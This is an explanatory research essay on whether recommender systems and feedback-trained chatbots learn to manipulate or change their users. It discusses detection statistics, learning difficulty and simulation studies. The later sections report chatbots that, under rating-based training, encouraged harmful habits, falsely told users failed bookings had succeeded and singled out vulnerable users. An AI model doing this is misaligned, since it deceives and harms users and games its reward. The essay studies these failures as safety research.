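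At p = 1.03, the best strategy shows four right items and raises the click probability only to 0.45, so the same first click would move the belief from 50 to just 53 percent. A common statistical standard allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and requires an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. By that standard, the recommender needs about 14 left items to detect the change in one user at p = 1.10. At p = 1.03, it needs about 750, enough to fill twenty-five sessions.

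More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Alice and Bob, the two students in Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, clicked on the same articles, Alice for the politics and Bob for the photographs of his friends. If both explanations make the clicks equally likely, the clicks don't change the recommender's belief. An article about student politics without those photographs would help tell the two students apart. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that any practical redesign of the record could easily remove such hidden influences. They also note that recommenders don't usually estimate users' interests explicitly, and use the record of past behaviour as a rough substitute.

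### When hidden states make a problem hard

A correct belief state contains everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so a planner can treat it as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. The calculation is still hard, as Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) explain in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. If the planner works directly from histories, the number it must consider grows exponentially with the length of the session. With three sources and two possible responses to each item, thirty recommendations can produce about 2 × 10²³ histories. Working with beliefs avoids this problem, but the number of beliefs needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of hidden states. Finding the exact optimum is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and even good approximations are hard to find in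 the worst case.

These results apply to a planner that already knows how users respond. A learner must also discover this from data, and in the worst case the number of sessions it needs grows exponentially with session length, as it does for combination locks.

The problem is easier when observations are informative. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) assumes that the distance between the predictions two beliefs make about the next observation is at least some fixed fraction of the distance between the beliefs themselves. If a user is either changed or unchanged, this fraction is the difference in click probability between the two states, which is 0.35 for the user with p = 1.10 and 0.05 for the user with p = 1.03. Under this assumption, a planner can find a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly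 than an exponential.

*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) builds on this result to give a learning method, which works because a short stretch of recent history is then enough to approximate the belief. Under a similar condition, *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* proves that the number of sessions a learner needs grows only polynomially, although its method may need an impractical amount of computation.

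Clicks often don't satisfy the condition, because it requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. The gradual user at p = 1.10 passes through three click probabilities in the first two steps (0.40, 0.44 and 0.484), but the recommender has only two possible observations, a click or no click. A group with the right mix of users at 0.40 and 0.484 clicks exactly as often as a group of users all at 0.44, so the recommender can't use a single response to distinguish the two groups.

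Dobson and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for planners under a weaker condition, called decodability. It requires that some method of guessing the hidden state from one observation has at least a fixed chance of being right, whatever the state is. When there are only a few possible states, random guessing meets this condition. Someone who knew exactly how users react could therefore calculate a good tampering strategy even if clicks revealed almost nothing about each user. A learner doesn't know how users react and has to estimate this from the clicks.

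### How many users it takes to see the gain

An operator can average over many users instead of trying to recognise a change in each one. In the thirty-item example, the number of clicks from an unchanged user has a variance of 30 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 7.2. To detect a difference of d clicks at the same 5 percent and 80 percent standard, an operator needs about

n = 2 × 7.2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

users in each of two groups, with one session per user:

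| Policy compared with a feed of left items | Gain in clicks | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1.03, one right item first | 0.048 | 49,000 |
| p = 1.03, four right items first | 0.105 | 10,200 |
| p = 1.10, one right item first | 0.86 | 150 |
| p = 1.10, seven right items first | 5.95 | A handful |

The earlier figure of 5,000 sessions per policy at p = 1.03 was lower because it only required the expected difference to be twice its standard error. A test with that many sessions would miss the difference about half the time.

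Detecting that users have changed takes far less data than detecting that the change increases total clicks. At p = 1.03, showing one right item leads to 0.348 extra clicks on later left items, and an operator who counted only those clicks could detect the effect with about 900 users per group. The right item itself loses 0.3 clicks, so detecting the small net gain takes 49,000 users per group.

Real users also differ from one another, which adds noise. If their initial click probabilities for left items had a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance would rise from 7.2 to about 15.9, and the test of the four-item strategy would need about 22,500 users per group instead of 10,200.

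Large platforms have far more users than this. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) compared different numbers of ads, with about a million members in each group that saw a fixed number. With groups of that size, a platform could detect a difference of about 0.01 clicks per session in the thirty-item example. Getting enough data is therefore less of a problem for a large platform than credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier recommendations caused a later gain.

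### Why single recommendations seem to make no difference

The calculations above compare whole policies that an operator has already chosen. A Q-learner instead compares actions in each situation, valuing each one as if the best possible actions will follow. The gap between the best action and the second best, called the advantage, can be tiny even when the best policy is much better than an ordinary one.

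At p = 1.10, the tampering strategy gets 5.95 more clicks than a feed of left items. But a recommender that opens with a left item can still start the seven right items one step later, which yields 17.6 expected clicks instead of 17.95, so opening with a right item adds only 0.35 clicks. At p = 1.03, it adds 0.041. A learner that already played perfectly after the first item would need about 64,000 sessions with each opening to detect a difference that small by comparing session totals.

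Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues at Google (2019) cite evidence in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* that some parts of the user state change over months, so a policy's influence can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. A single recommendation then has almost no effect on the user, and differences in immediate reward easily hide that small effect.

Their model has two kinds of item. "Choc" is immediately appealing but makes users less satisfied with the service, while "Kale" attracts less immediate engagement but makes them more satisfied. With each item, a running total shrinks by a tenth, then rises by 1 for Kale or falls by 1 for Choc. Satisfaction is an S-shaped function of this total, and expected engagement is satisfaction multiplied by 8 for Choc or by 2 for Kale. In the long run, engagement per item averages about 0.6 for a feed of only Choc, 1.8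 for a feed of only Kale, and 2.9 for a feed that repeats two Kale items and one Choc item. The best action depends on how satisfied the user is, but the two actions have similar values at any given level of satisfaction.

Mladenov and colleagues then added noise to the satisfaction level that the learner used and ran table-based Q-learning ten times. Except at the highest levels of satisfaction, the estimated values of Choc and Kale became practically indistinguishable, and the resulting policies were very poor.

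Their analysis also explains why more data may not help. Let ε be the largest error in the probabilities that a learner's summary of the history gives for the user's next state. The resulting error in an action's estimated value can be as large as

ε × r_max / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest expected reward from a single recommendation. If the advantage is less than twice this error, the learner may rank the actions wrongly. At γ = 0.99, an ε of only 0.0001 allows an error as large as r_max. This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors may be much smaller. But the error comes from information that the summary leaves out, so it remains however many sessions the learner sees.

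### Holding an action fixed

As a remedy, Mladenov and colleagues propose making the learner repeat each action several times before choosing again. When the learner chooses one item at a time, it can correct a poor choice immediately, so the choice loses little reward and is hard to recognise as poor. Repeating the choice makes the losses add up and so makes them easier to detect, an effect they call advantage amplification.

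Suppose that the recommender in the thirty-item example chooses a source for seven items at a time. At p = 1.10, opening with a block of right items still leads to 17.95 clicks. The best alternative, showing a block of left items first and then the right items, leads to 15.5. The advantage of opening with right items has risen from 0.35 clicks to 2.45.

Repeating actions lowers the best achievable total, because the recommender can't switch at the best moment. With blocks of five, the best total in the example is 16.61 clicks. Mladenov and colleagues prove that this loss is small when the value of each action changes slowly. Over a long horizon, the loss is at most 2kL/(1 − γ), where k is the number of repetitions and L is the most that an action's optimal value can change in one step.

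In their experiments, the learner explored at random for 30,000 steps, in some runs with blocks of three or five items. At γ = 0.99, repetition improved performance by up to almost a factor of two. Penalizing the learner slightly whenever it switched actions also helped, but less, and too large a penalty made the policy worse than no penalty. They suspect that repetition did better partly because it also changed how the learner explored.

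That second effect matters for tampering. A learner that explores 10 percent of the time opens only about one session in 22 billion with the run of items that changes the threshold user. If it chose items in blocks of seven, it would open about one session in thirty with that run.

The method is meant to help recommenders keep users satisfied over the long term. Choc items in the model stand partly for manipulative or provocative content, so amplifying advantages in this model should push the learner to show less of that content. But the method amplifies the effect of any slow change that increases reward, whether or not the change is good for the user. Engineers who adopt it for its intended purpose would also make tampering strategies easier for the learner to find, if such strategies exist.

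### How users respond to ads over months

All these calculations depend on how strongly real people react. The clearest long-run measurements come from advertising, where operators can hold a treatment fixed for months.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether users learn to ignore the ads on its search pages or pay more attention to them. Such changes are often much smaller than the immediate effect of showing different ads. The researchers therefore gave one group of users a different set of ads, usually for about three months, and then showed every group the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned. In a second design, they made comparisons with fresh users each day, which let them follow the change as it happened. Users' willingness to click rose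 or fell with the quality of the ads they had seen and gradually approached a new level.

The long-term effects on smartphones were strong enough that Google cut the number of search ads by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business. Like a tampering strategy, this gives up some immediate clicks to change users' habits and gain more clicks later, although users presumably welcomed it. Analysts found this strategy through experiments designed to measure slow changes. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that a short test might have supported showing more ads.

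They also describe having "extremely small data", even at Google. Each experiment involved many users but provided only one observation of how a change in ads affected people over several months. A learner trying to predict the long-run effects of many policies has the same shortage of data.

The size of the slow response varies between services. On LinkedIn, Yan and colleagues reduced the minimum gap between ads from six to three for some members and increased it to nine for others. Over three months, members who saw more ads became less likely to click on them, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Less active members changed more slowly but ended up changing more. Most of the long-term effects were still growing when the researchers reported them, but they found no measurable long-term effect on the total number of interactions with the feed.

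Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, found a much larger delayed response on the music service Pandora. They assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of audio advertising and kept the assignments fixed for 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a shorter experiment would have suggested.

In effect, these experiments apply Mladenov and colleagues' remedy by repeating the same treatment for months. They show that users do change slowly, sometimes enough to affect an operator's decisions. But users who grow tired of ads are reacting to interruptions, and that reaction is weak evidence about how recommendations affect their opinions or tastes.

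### Opposing views and political feeds

Kasirzadeh and Evans based their simulated users' reaction mainly on an experiment by Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. Bail and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered some of the participants $11 to spend a month following an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from the other political side.

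Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations. For the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the messages, the estimated effect was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant. In the simulation, users on both sides react equally strongly.

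The simulation also assumes a much faster reaction. At p = 1.10, seven opposing items nearly double the user's click probability for items from their own side. The accounts in the experiment posted about 720 messages in a month. Bail and colleagues measured opinions, not clicks, so their result doesn't give a value for p. But even on the generous assumption that all 720 messages together doubled a person's readiness to click on items from their own side, each message would multiply it by only about 1.001. Tampering in the thirty-item example requires at least 1.026. At 1.001, an opposing item would increase total clicks only if nearly 800 left items followed it and the effect lasted that long. A tampering strategy could still exist for a recommender with a horizon of a month or more, but the advantage of each item would be tiny.

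Later experiments make even the direction of the effect uncertain. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail and colleagues' result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the opposing side reduced people's hostility towards it. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users during the 2020 American election. These users saw more content from the other side, but the change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of their attitudes, including ideological extremity and hostility between parties. If opposing items don't make most users more partisan, the particular strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation doesn't exist for them.

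An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find that a feed changed some political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement. It also made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

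The researchers found no detectable effect on which party people identified with. In a summary published by the University of St.Gallen, they suggest that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, concludes from the conflicting results on Facebook and X that effects on opinions vary between platforms, populations and moments. He adds that ranking also changes what people post, because they learn which messages spread. Recommendations can therefore also change users' opinions slowly, by changing what other people post. This effect is even harder for a learner to trace, because a recommendation to one person can affect what many others see later.

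The result on X shows that a feed can change its users, but not that it did so because the change increased engagement. The algorithmic feed may have been more engaging from the start, and the shift in opinions may have been preference drift that brought no extra clicks. To find out, researchers would need to show the same feed to people whose opinions had changed and people whose opinions had not, then compare how much they engage with it, as Google did with ads.

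However, a recommender could easily observe part of the change on X. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and its users began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after switching back to the chronological feed, which helps explain why the effects persisted. A platform records whom each user follows, so a learner with access to that record could observe this change without having to infer it from a small difference in clicks.

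## Whether neural networks learn the strategy

Even if the data show how users have changed, a learner still has to turn that information into a policy, which is premise 4 of the argument for discovery. On real platforms the learner is usually a neural network, which computes its estimates for all situations from the same weights. Correcting one estimate therefore changes many others, which can make a tampering strategy easier or harder to learn.

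### What happens when users share one network

Suppose a platform has 100 kinds of left-leaning user, who differ in their other interests but all react to right items with p = 1.03. Detecting the benefit of one early right item takes about 49,000 users on each of two policies, or 98,000 in total. A table with separate entries for each kind of user needs 98,000 users of every kind, or 9.8 million overall. A network that estimates a single reaction for all 100 kinds could need as few as 98,000 overall. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), which describes podcast recommendation at Spotify, similarly treats reinforcement learning as learning across users to improve repeated interactions with each one.

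Sharing can also hide a reaction. Suppose half of the users react with p = 1.10, while right items make the other half more moderate, multiplying their click probability for left items by 0.9 each time. Opening with a right item gains 0.86 clicks from a user in the first half and loses 1.46 from a user in the second. If the network can't distinguish them, opening with a right item loses 0.30 clicks on average in its data, and it learns to show everyone left items. It misses the 5.95 extra clicks that tampering would bring from each user in the first half. If three quarters of users reacted with p = 1.10, opening with a right item would gain 0.28 clicks on average, and the network would learn to do so for everyone, including the quarter who click less as a result.

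Deep Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of actions, because its update uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is usually too high. If three actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 click, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 clicks too high. The update then carries this error into the estimated value of the preceding action.

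Networks are usually least accurate where they have little data, such as in sessions that began with several right items. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1 click in those sessions and 0.2 in ordinary ones, right items would appear to lead to about 0.68 more clicks than they do. That exceeds the 0.3 clicks lost by showing a right item, so the learner would start showing right items even to users who don't react to them. With live users, the new data would correct this mistake and might also reveal a real reaction, but a learner that trains on a fixed log gets no new data to correct it.

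Policy-gradient methods don't take this maximum, but they can settle too early on a simpler policy. A feed of left items earns immediate clicks, so training soon makes right items rare. If their probability falls to one in a thousand, the learner needs about 40,000 sessions to get forty that start with a right item, which is roughly the number needed to detect the benefit at p = 1.10. With 10 percent exploration, it would need 1,200.

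### A network that learned to move its users

Carroll and colleagues tested a policy-gradient learner in their 2022 paper on preference shifts. They represent preferences and items as directions on a circle. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. At each of ten steps, the recommender shows a slate, which is a mixture of item types, and the user must choose one item. The probability of choosing item x is proportional to

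(share of x in the slate) × exp(β × engagement from x)

β sets how consistently users choose what they prefer, and it peaks at 1 for users at 80 degrees and at 4 for users at 270 degrees. If a slate contained every type of item equally, average engagement with the chosen item would be about 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees and about 0.86 for a user at 270 degrees. This difference gives the recommender a reason to change its users, so the simulation builds in Russell's idea that a recommender benefits from more predictable users.

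The users start near 130 degrees. After each slate, they expect the next one to contain even more of whatever was common in the last, and they tend to adopt preferences that would suit such a feed. They move towards what they see, unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisans. With random recommendations, most drift towards 80 degrees.

The recommender was a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Carroll and colleagues trained it with PPO to choose among six slates, each centred on a different direction. They trained two policies with the same setup except for the discount factor, which was 0.99 for one and 0 for the other. They also trained penalised versions, whose reward included how well the chosen items suited the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations.

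This table gives average totals over ten steps for 1,000 simulated users:

| Policy | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, out of a possible 10. But the value of what users chose, judged by their initial preferences, fell from 1.99 to −0.08, about the same as for items picked at random. The long-horizon policy drove users strongly away from their starting point and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The myopic policy had a similar but much weaker effect.

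The discount factor would have made little difference if users' preferences had been fixed, because a slate could then have affected later engagement only by revealing more about the user. The larger shift under long-horizon training is therefore good evidence that the network learned to change users' preferences because doing so increased its reward.

However, the gain of 1.78 probably overstates how much of the reward came from changing users. The penalised myopic policy reached 6.20 while keeping users' choices closer to their initial preferences, so a recommender could beat the ordinary myopic policy without changing users as much. The standard errors are all below 0.1, but they measure variation across simulated users, not across repeated training runs.

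Several features made the strategy easy to learn. There were only six slates and ten steps, and users could not leave. The network also received running estimates of each user's initial and current preferences, so it didn't have to infer them from the user's choices. Carroll and colleagues added these estimates to speed up training, and note that they don't change which policy is best. The estimates do make training more likely to reach that policy, which is what premise 4 is about. Training took less than half an hour on a laptop. Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not every real setting will be like this.

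### Finding the strategy in a model of users

In the experiment above, the recommender trained directly on the simulated users. An operator might not want to try unproven recommendations on real people, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-horizon recommender entirely inside a model of the users. They collected 10,000 ten-step sessions and used 7,500 of them to train a small transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. The transformer used the slates and choices so far to estimate a user's current preferences and predict the next choice. They then trained the recommender on these predicted users.

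When Carroll and colleagues tested this policy on the original simulated users, it reached an engagement of 6.40. The items it chose had a value of −1.24 under the users' initial preferences, even lower than the items chosen by the policy trained directly on those users. The network had therefore found a strategy for shifting users' preferences before it had shown them any items.

This route weakens the protection that comes from a lack of exploration. A recommender can try any number of losing sequences in a model without annoying anyone, and the log doesn't need to contain the whole strategy. In half of the logged sessions, every slate was drawn at random from a set of 72, most dominated by one type of content. About 28 of the training sessions in that half would have opened with three slates centred within 30 degrees of 270. The chance that even one contained ten such slates in a row is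 about one in 3,500. A policy that needed a long run of such slates would depend on the transformer combining what it had learned from shorter runs.

The log was unusually informative, though. In the other half of the sessions, users saw an even mixture of content 80 percent of the time and a random slate from the same set otherwise. No slate in the log depended on the user's tastes, so the data resembled a randomised experiment on how slates change people. Carroll and colleagues also gave the model the correct rule for how users choose, including how β varies around the circle. The transformer therefore had to learn how preferences move, but not that users near 270 degrees are more consistent.

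Even with this help, the model underestimated the strongest strategy. It predicted an engagement of 5.58 for the policy trained directly on users, which actually achieved 7.49, and 6.49 for the policy trained inside the model, which achieved 6.40. A learner trained only in this model would therefore have ended up with the weaker strategy. The error would also matter to an operator who used the model as a safety check. Measured by initial preferences, the model predicted a value of 1.28 for the choices of the policy trained directly on users, when the true value was −0.08. The model did correctly rank both penalised policies above the unpenalised ones on the sum of the three scores.

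### Simulators built from real logs

Engineers already train recommenders in learned user simulators. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on engagement records from a short-video platform. They started with 636 million events from 2.5 million users and kept 435,000 samples, each with a history of 150 steps. The model predicts a user's response to a candidate item from the user's history. A smaller recommender then proposes several items for the same history and receives the predicted rating of each as its reward.

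That reward covers only one recommendation, so training doesn't reward changing the user. But Li and colleagues define the next state as the history plus the new item and the user's response, so engineers could chain predicted responses into long simulated sessions and train on the total reward. The recommender could then find tampering strategies that work in the simulator, whether or not they work on people.

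Ordinary logs make such mistakes likely, because earlier recommenders chose items to suit each user. Suppose that nobody reacts to right items, but half of the users are active and click on left items with probability 0.5, while the others do so with probability 0.3. An old recommender opened with a right item only for active users. If nothing else in the log distinguishes the two groups, a model trained on it will predict 14.6 clicks from a session that opens with a right item and 9 from a session of only left items. A new recommender that opens with a right item for everyone will get 11.7 clicks per session on average, compared with 12 from left items alone. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns about this general problem, which it calls "training on simulator artifacts".

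Simulators can also miss reactions that real users have. According to *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), current simulators that use language models generally produce realistic short-term responses but fail to capture fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. A recommender can't learn to exploit a shift that its simulator doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues propose a simulator with three changing internal states for each user, calibrated against real logs. They intend it for testing recommenders before deployment, but a simulator that reproduced slow changes accurately would also let a long-horizon learner find strategies that depend on them.

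Some simulators are built to produce training data for recommenders that use reinforcement learning. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (2024) does this with a language model that analyses items and explicit rules that decide how users respond. *RecoMind* tested a long-horizon policy against a one-step policy over 100,000 simulated sessions. The long-horizon policy increased watching by 2.9 percent and long watches by 9.1 percent, and users hid 2.5 percent fewer items. These measures can't show whether the gain came from matching users' existing tastes or from changing them.

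### How other deep learners compare

The deep learner that Sparr rewarded for all clicks had little to gain from changing users, and it shifted their beliefs more early in training than later. The learner rewarded only for clicks on extreme items had to change users to get much reward, and it needed longer training. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) uses PPO to steer simulated opinions through a recommender, with a reward for bringing them close to a chosen target. A learner has to manipulate users to do well on either of these last two rewards, so the results are weak evidence about whether a learner rewarded for ordinary engagement would discover manipulation.

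In a bachelor's thesis, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pantea (2022) compared two deep Q-learners on users whose interests grew or faded as they used the recommender. One learner treated every ordered list of documents as a separate action. With 100 documents and five places in the list, that would mean about 9 billion actions, compared with the six slates in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. The other learner calculated the value of a list from the values of its items and performed 10.57 percent better. With a moderate discount factor, both failed to give up immediate reward for long-term engagement. A discount factor above 0 therefore does not guarantee that a deep learner will pursue delayed gains.

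*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) tested a wider range of neural recommenders in four simulated settings, two of them with user models learned from data. Before any recommendations, each simulated user scored every item on its own. This let the researchers check later whether users clicked on items they had originally favoured.

Methods that took account of the whole list got more clicks than methods that scored each item separately, but a smaller share of those clicks went to users' original favourites. In one case, the recommender exploited people's tendency to choose an item after seeing similar but worse ones beside it. This works within a single list and needs neither delayed credit nor a lasting change in the user, so it is easier to learn than the strategy in the thirty-item example.

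Zhu and colleagues also tested recommenders that choose items over several rounds. Those that used a person's recent behaviour caused larger changes in preferences. However, the trained recommenders were generally more manipulative when their training data came from a more manipulative policy, so some may have picked up the behaviour from that data instead of discovering it.

The experiments differ so much that their results can't be combined into a rate of discovery:

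| Experiment | Choices at each step | Horizon | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Six slates | Ten steps, γ = 0.99 | Move towards what they expect to see | Moved users much further than myopic training did |
| Sparr, reward for all clicks | Seven categories | Up to 500 steps | Move towards similar views and away from distant ones; may leave | Little change in beliefs |
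| Pantea | Ordered lists of documents | Whole sessions, moderate γ | Interests grow or fade with use | Myopic behaviour |
| Zhu and colleagues, several rounds | Items or lists | Several rounds | Hand-written rules or models learned from data | More clicks, with larger shifts in preferences |
| Li and colleagues | Several candidate items | One step | Language model trained on real logs | No reward for later effects |

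Networks most clearly learned to tamper in the experiment with the fewest choices and a strong built-in reward for changing users. The learners that didn't tamper had either little to gain from it or difficulty with delayed rewards, so their results don't show that networks generally miss profitable strategies.

Recommenders without neural networks can also change simulated users substantially. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy and Nair, 2024) analysed a simple linear learner that treats users' preferences as fixed, although they move towards what it recommends. The more the learner favoured items that already looked best, the more it could polarise users. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a recommender that kept a running average of how often users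 accepted each type of content. Most users for whom most content was addictive developed addiction-like behaviour. Neither learner planned ahead, so both cases are preference drift.

### Whether larger networks would find more

Most of these simulations use small networks, such as Carroll and colleagues' recommender, which had a memory of 64 units. Larger networks might find strategies that small ones miss, and Krueger and colleagues' accuracy threshold on the simulated news site suggests that stronger learners exploit more of the available strategies. But none of these studies compares how much recommenders tamper when they differ only in size.

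Evidence from other kinds of reinforcement learning is mixed. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) trained simulated bodies to reach goals and found that performance often jumped once a network passed a critical depth. A humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards its target, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In a maze, a 64-layer network struggled to get around a wall, but a 256-layer network learned to vault over it. If the same is true of tampering strategies, a small network's failure to find one is only weak evidence that a much larger network would also fail.

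But *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that simply enlarging a standard network made it worse at Atari games. It traced the problem to the connection between the part that processes images and the part that chooses actions. Extra capacity therefore helps only if the network has a suitable design.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, recommenders with more powerful models were more sensitive to how manipulative their training data were. So larger networks might tamper more when they learn from a manipulative predecessor's data, without being much more likely to discover tampering from clean data. A test of the effect of network size would have to vary the training data too. It would also need a record of users' initial preferences, because a larger network may increase engagement simply by matching them better.

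## Whether language models trained on user feedback find it

The networks that Carroll and colleagues and Sparr trained started with no knowledge of people and had to learn from simulated clicks which items would influence a user. A large language model, by contrast, has already learned from a great deal of human writing, including sales pitches, apologies and quarrels, before it begins training on user feedback. It can write something persuasive on its first attempt, so it needs far less exploration than a recommender that starts from click data. It can also infer much of the user state from the conversation. For example, a man who writes that he is afraid his work will suffer if he gives up smoking reveals more about himself than a click could.

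Premises 2 and 3, about coverage and observation, are therefore easier to satisfy for a chatbot than for a news feed, but premise 1, about delayed credit, is no easier. A user can rate a reply within seconds, but a change that develops over months of conversation is as hard to trace to its cause as one over months of scrolling.

### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Companies have good reasons to train chatbots on their users' ratings. These ratings are free, while annotators must be paid, and a chatbot that users like may keep them coming back. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what such training can produce. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model that had already gone through safety training, in four simulated settings.

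In "therapy-talk", a user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking, says they strongly want to indulge it, and rates a single reply. In "political-questions", the user's question reveals their views, and again they rate one reply. The other two settings last two turns. In "booking-assistance", the chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentions the error. In "action-advice", a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, decides after reading the reply, and continues the conversation. The simulation gives users who go ahead a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.

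Other language models played the users and produced the ratings. Each round of training ran one conversation from each of 160 starting situations per environment. The procedure ranked the conversations by total rating and kept the top sixteenth as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. It then trained the chatbot on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which doesn't need a good and a bad answer to the same question. The updated chatbot held the conversations in the next round.

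This procedure includes no deliberate exploration, so the chatbot's behaviour varies only because a language model picks its words partly at random. Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations, and the highest-rated behaviour often directly contradicted its safety training. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued, which surprised Williams and colleagues. The chatbot encouraged substance abuse and theft, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and strongly agreed with political views, however extreme.

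A rough calculation shows how selection can work this quickly. Suppose one reply in a hundred mildly encourages the user's habit, and these replies get the best ratings. A batch of 160 conversations contains 1.6 of them on average. If the procedure keeps ten conversations as good examples, encouraging replies make up 16 percent of those examples, compared with 1 percent of all replies. KTO doesn't reproduce the mixture of its examples exactly, but a few such rounds can make a rare kind of reply common. Stronger encouragement, which hardly ever occurred before, then begins to appear in the samples.

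These users resemble the gradual user more than the threshold user, because a slightly more encouraging reply can get a slightly better rating. Williams and colleagues also found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, but learned more slowly and less reliably.

### When only 2 percent of users are vulnerable

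Many real users would rate a difficult truth higher than encouragement to keep drinking, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and a group who didn't. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

A learner has to tell the two groups apart to benefit from such a small minority. If encouragement raised a vulnerable user's rating by one point and lowered anyone else's by one point, encouraging everybody would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, and encouraging only vulnerable users would raise it by 0.02 points.

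The chatbot could distinguish them because each conversation began with a profile of the user, including their age, job, history and character traits. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, by contrast, used the first quarter of a session to identify the kind of user. The profiles of vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot still learned to target these users when their profiles did not describe them as gullible.

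This is strong evidence that a language model can find and use cues to a hidden user state, but the simulation supplied those cues. Another language model wrote the two groups' profiles from different instructions, so the groups probably differed more consistently than vulnerable people and others do in reality. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might still collect enough information to recognise vulnerable users.

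### Winning approval or changing the user

Flattery earns reward without changing the user, like showing left items to the left-leaning user in the thirty-item example. Tampering changes the user in a way that leads to more reward later. We can tell them apart by asking whether the chatbot's behaviour would still earn a higher rating if the user's preferences, opinions and plans stayed fixed during the conversation. If it would, the chatbot is winning approval, not tampering.

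| Behaviour that emerged | Why ratings rise | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging a harmful habit | The user already wants encouragement | Approval now |
| Agreeing with extreme political views | The user already holds those views | Approval now |
| Claiming that a failed booking succeeded | The user can't see the error | Approval now, through deception |
| Talking the user out of a booking | A user who gives up the plan has less reason to complain | Changes a plan for a gain within the conversation |
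| Leaving out the risks of a harmful activity | The user tries it, enjoys it and rates later replies higher | Changes a decision for a later gain |

Most of the behaviour is approval-seeking. Encouragement to drink in a therapy-style conversation might well make a real person drink more, but the chatbot receives its only rating before that happens, so training doesn't reward the change. A user who believes a false claim about a booking now has a false belief about a ticket but still wants the same things as before.

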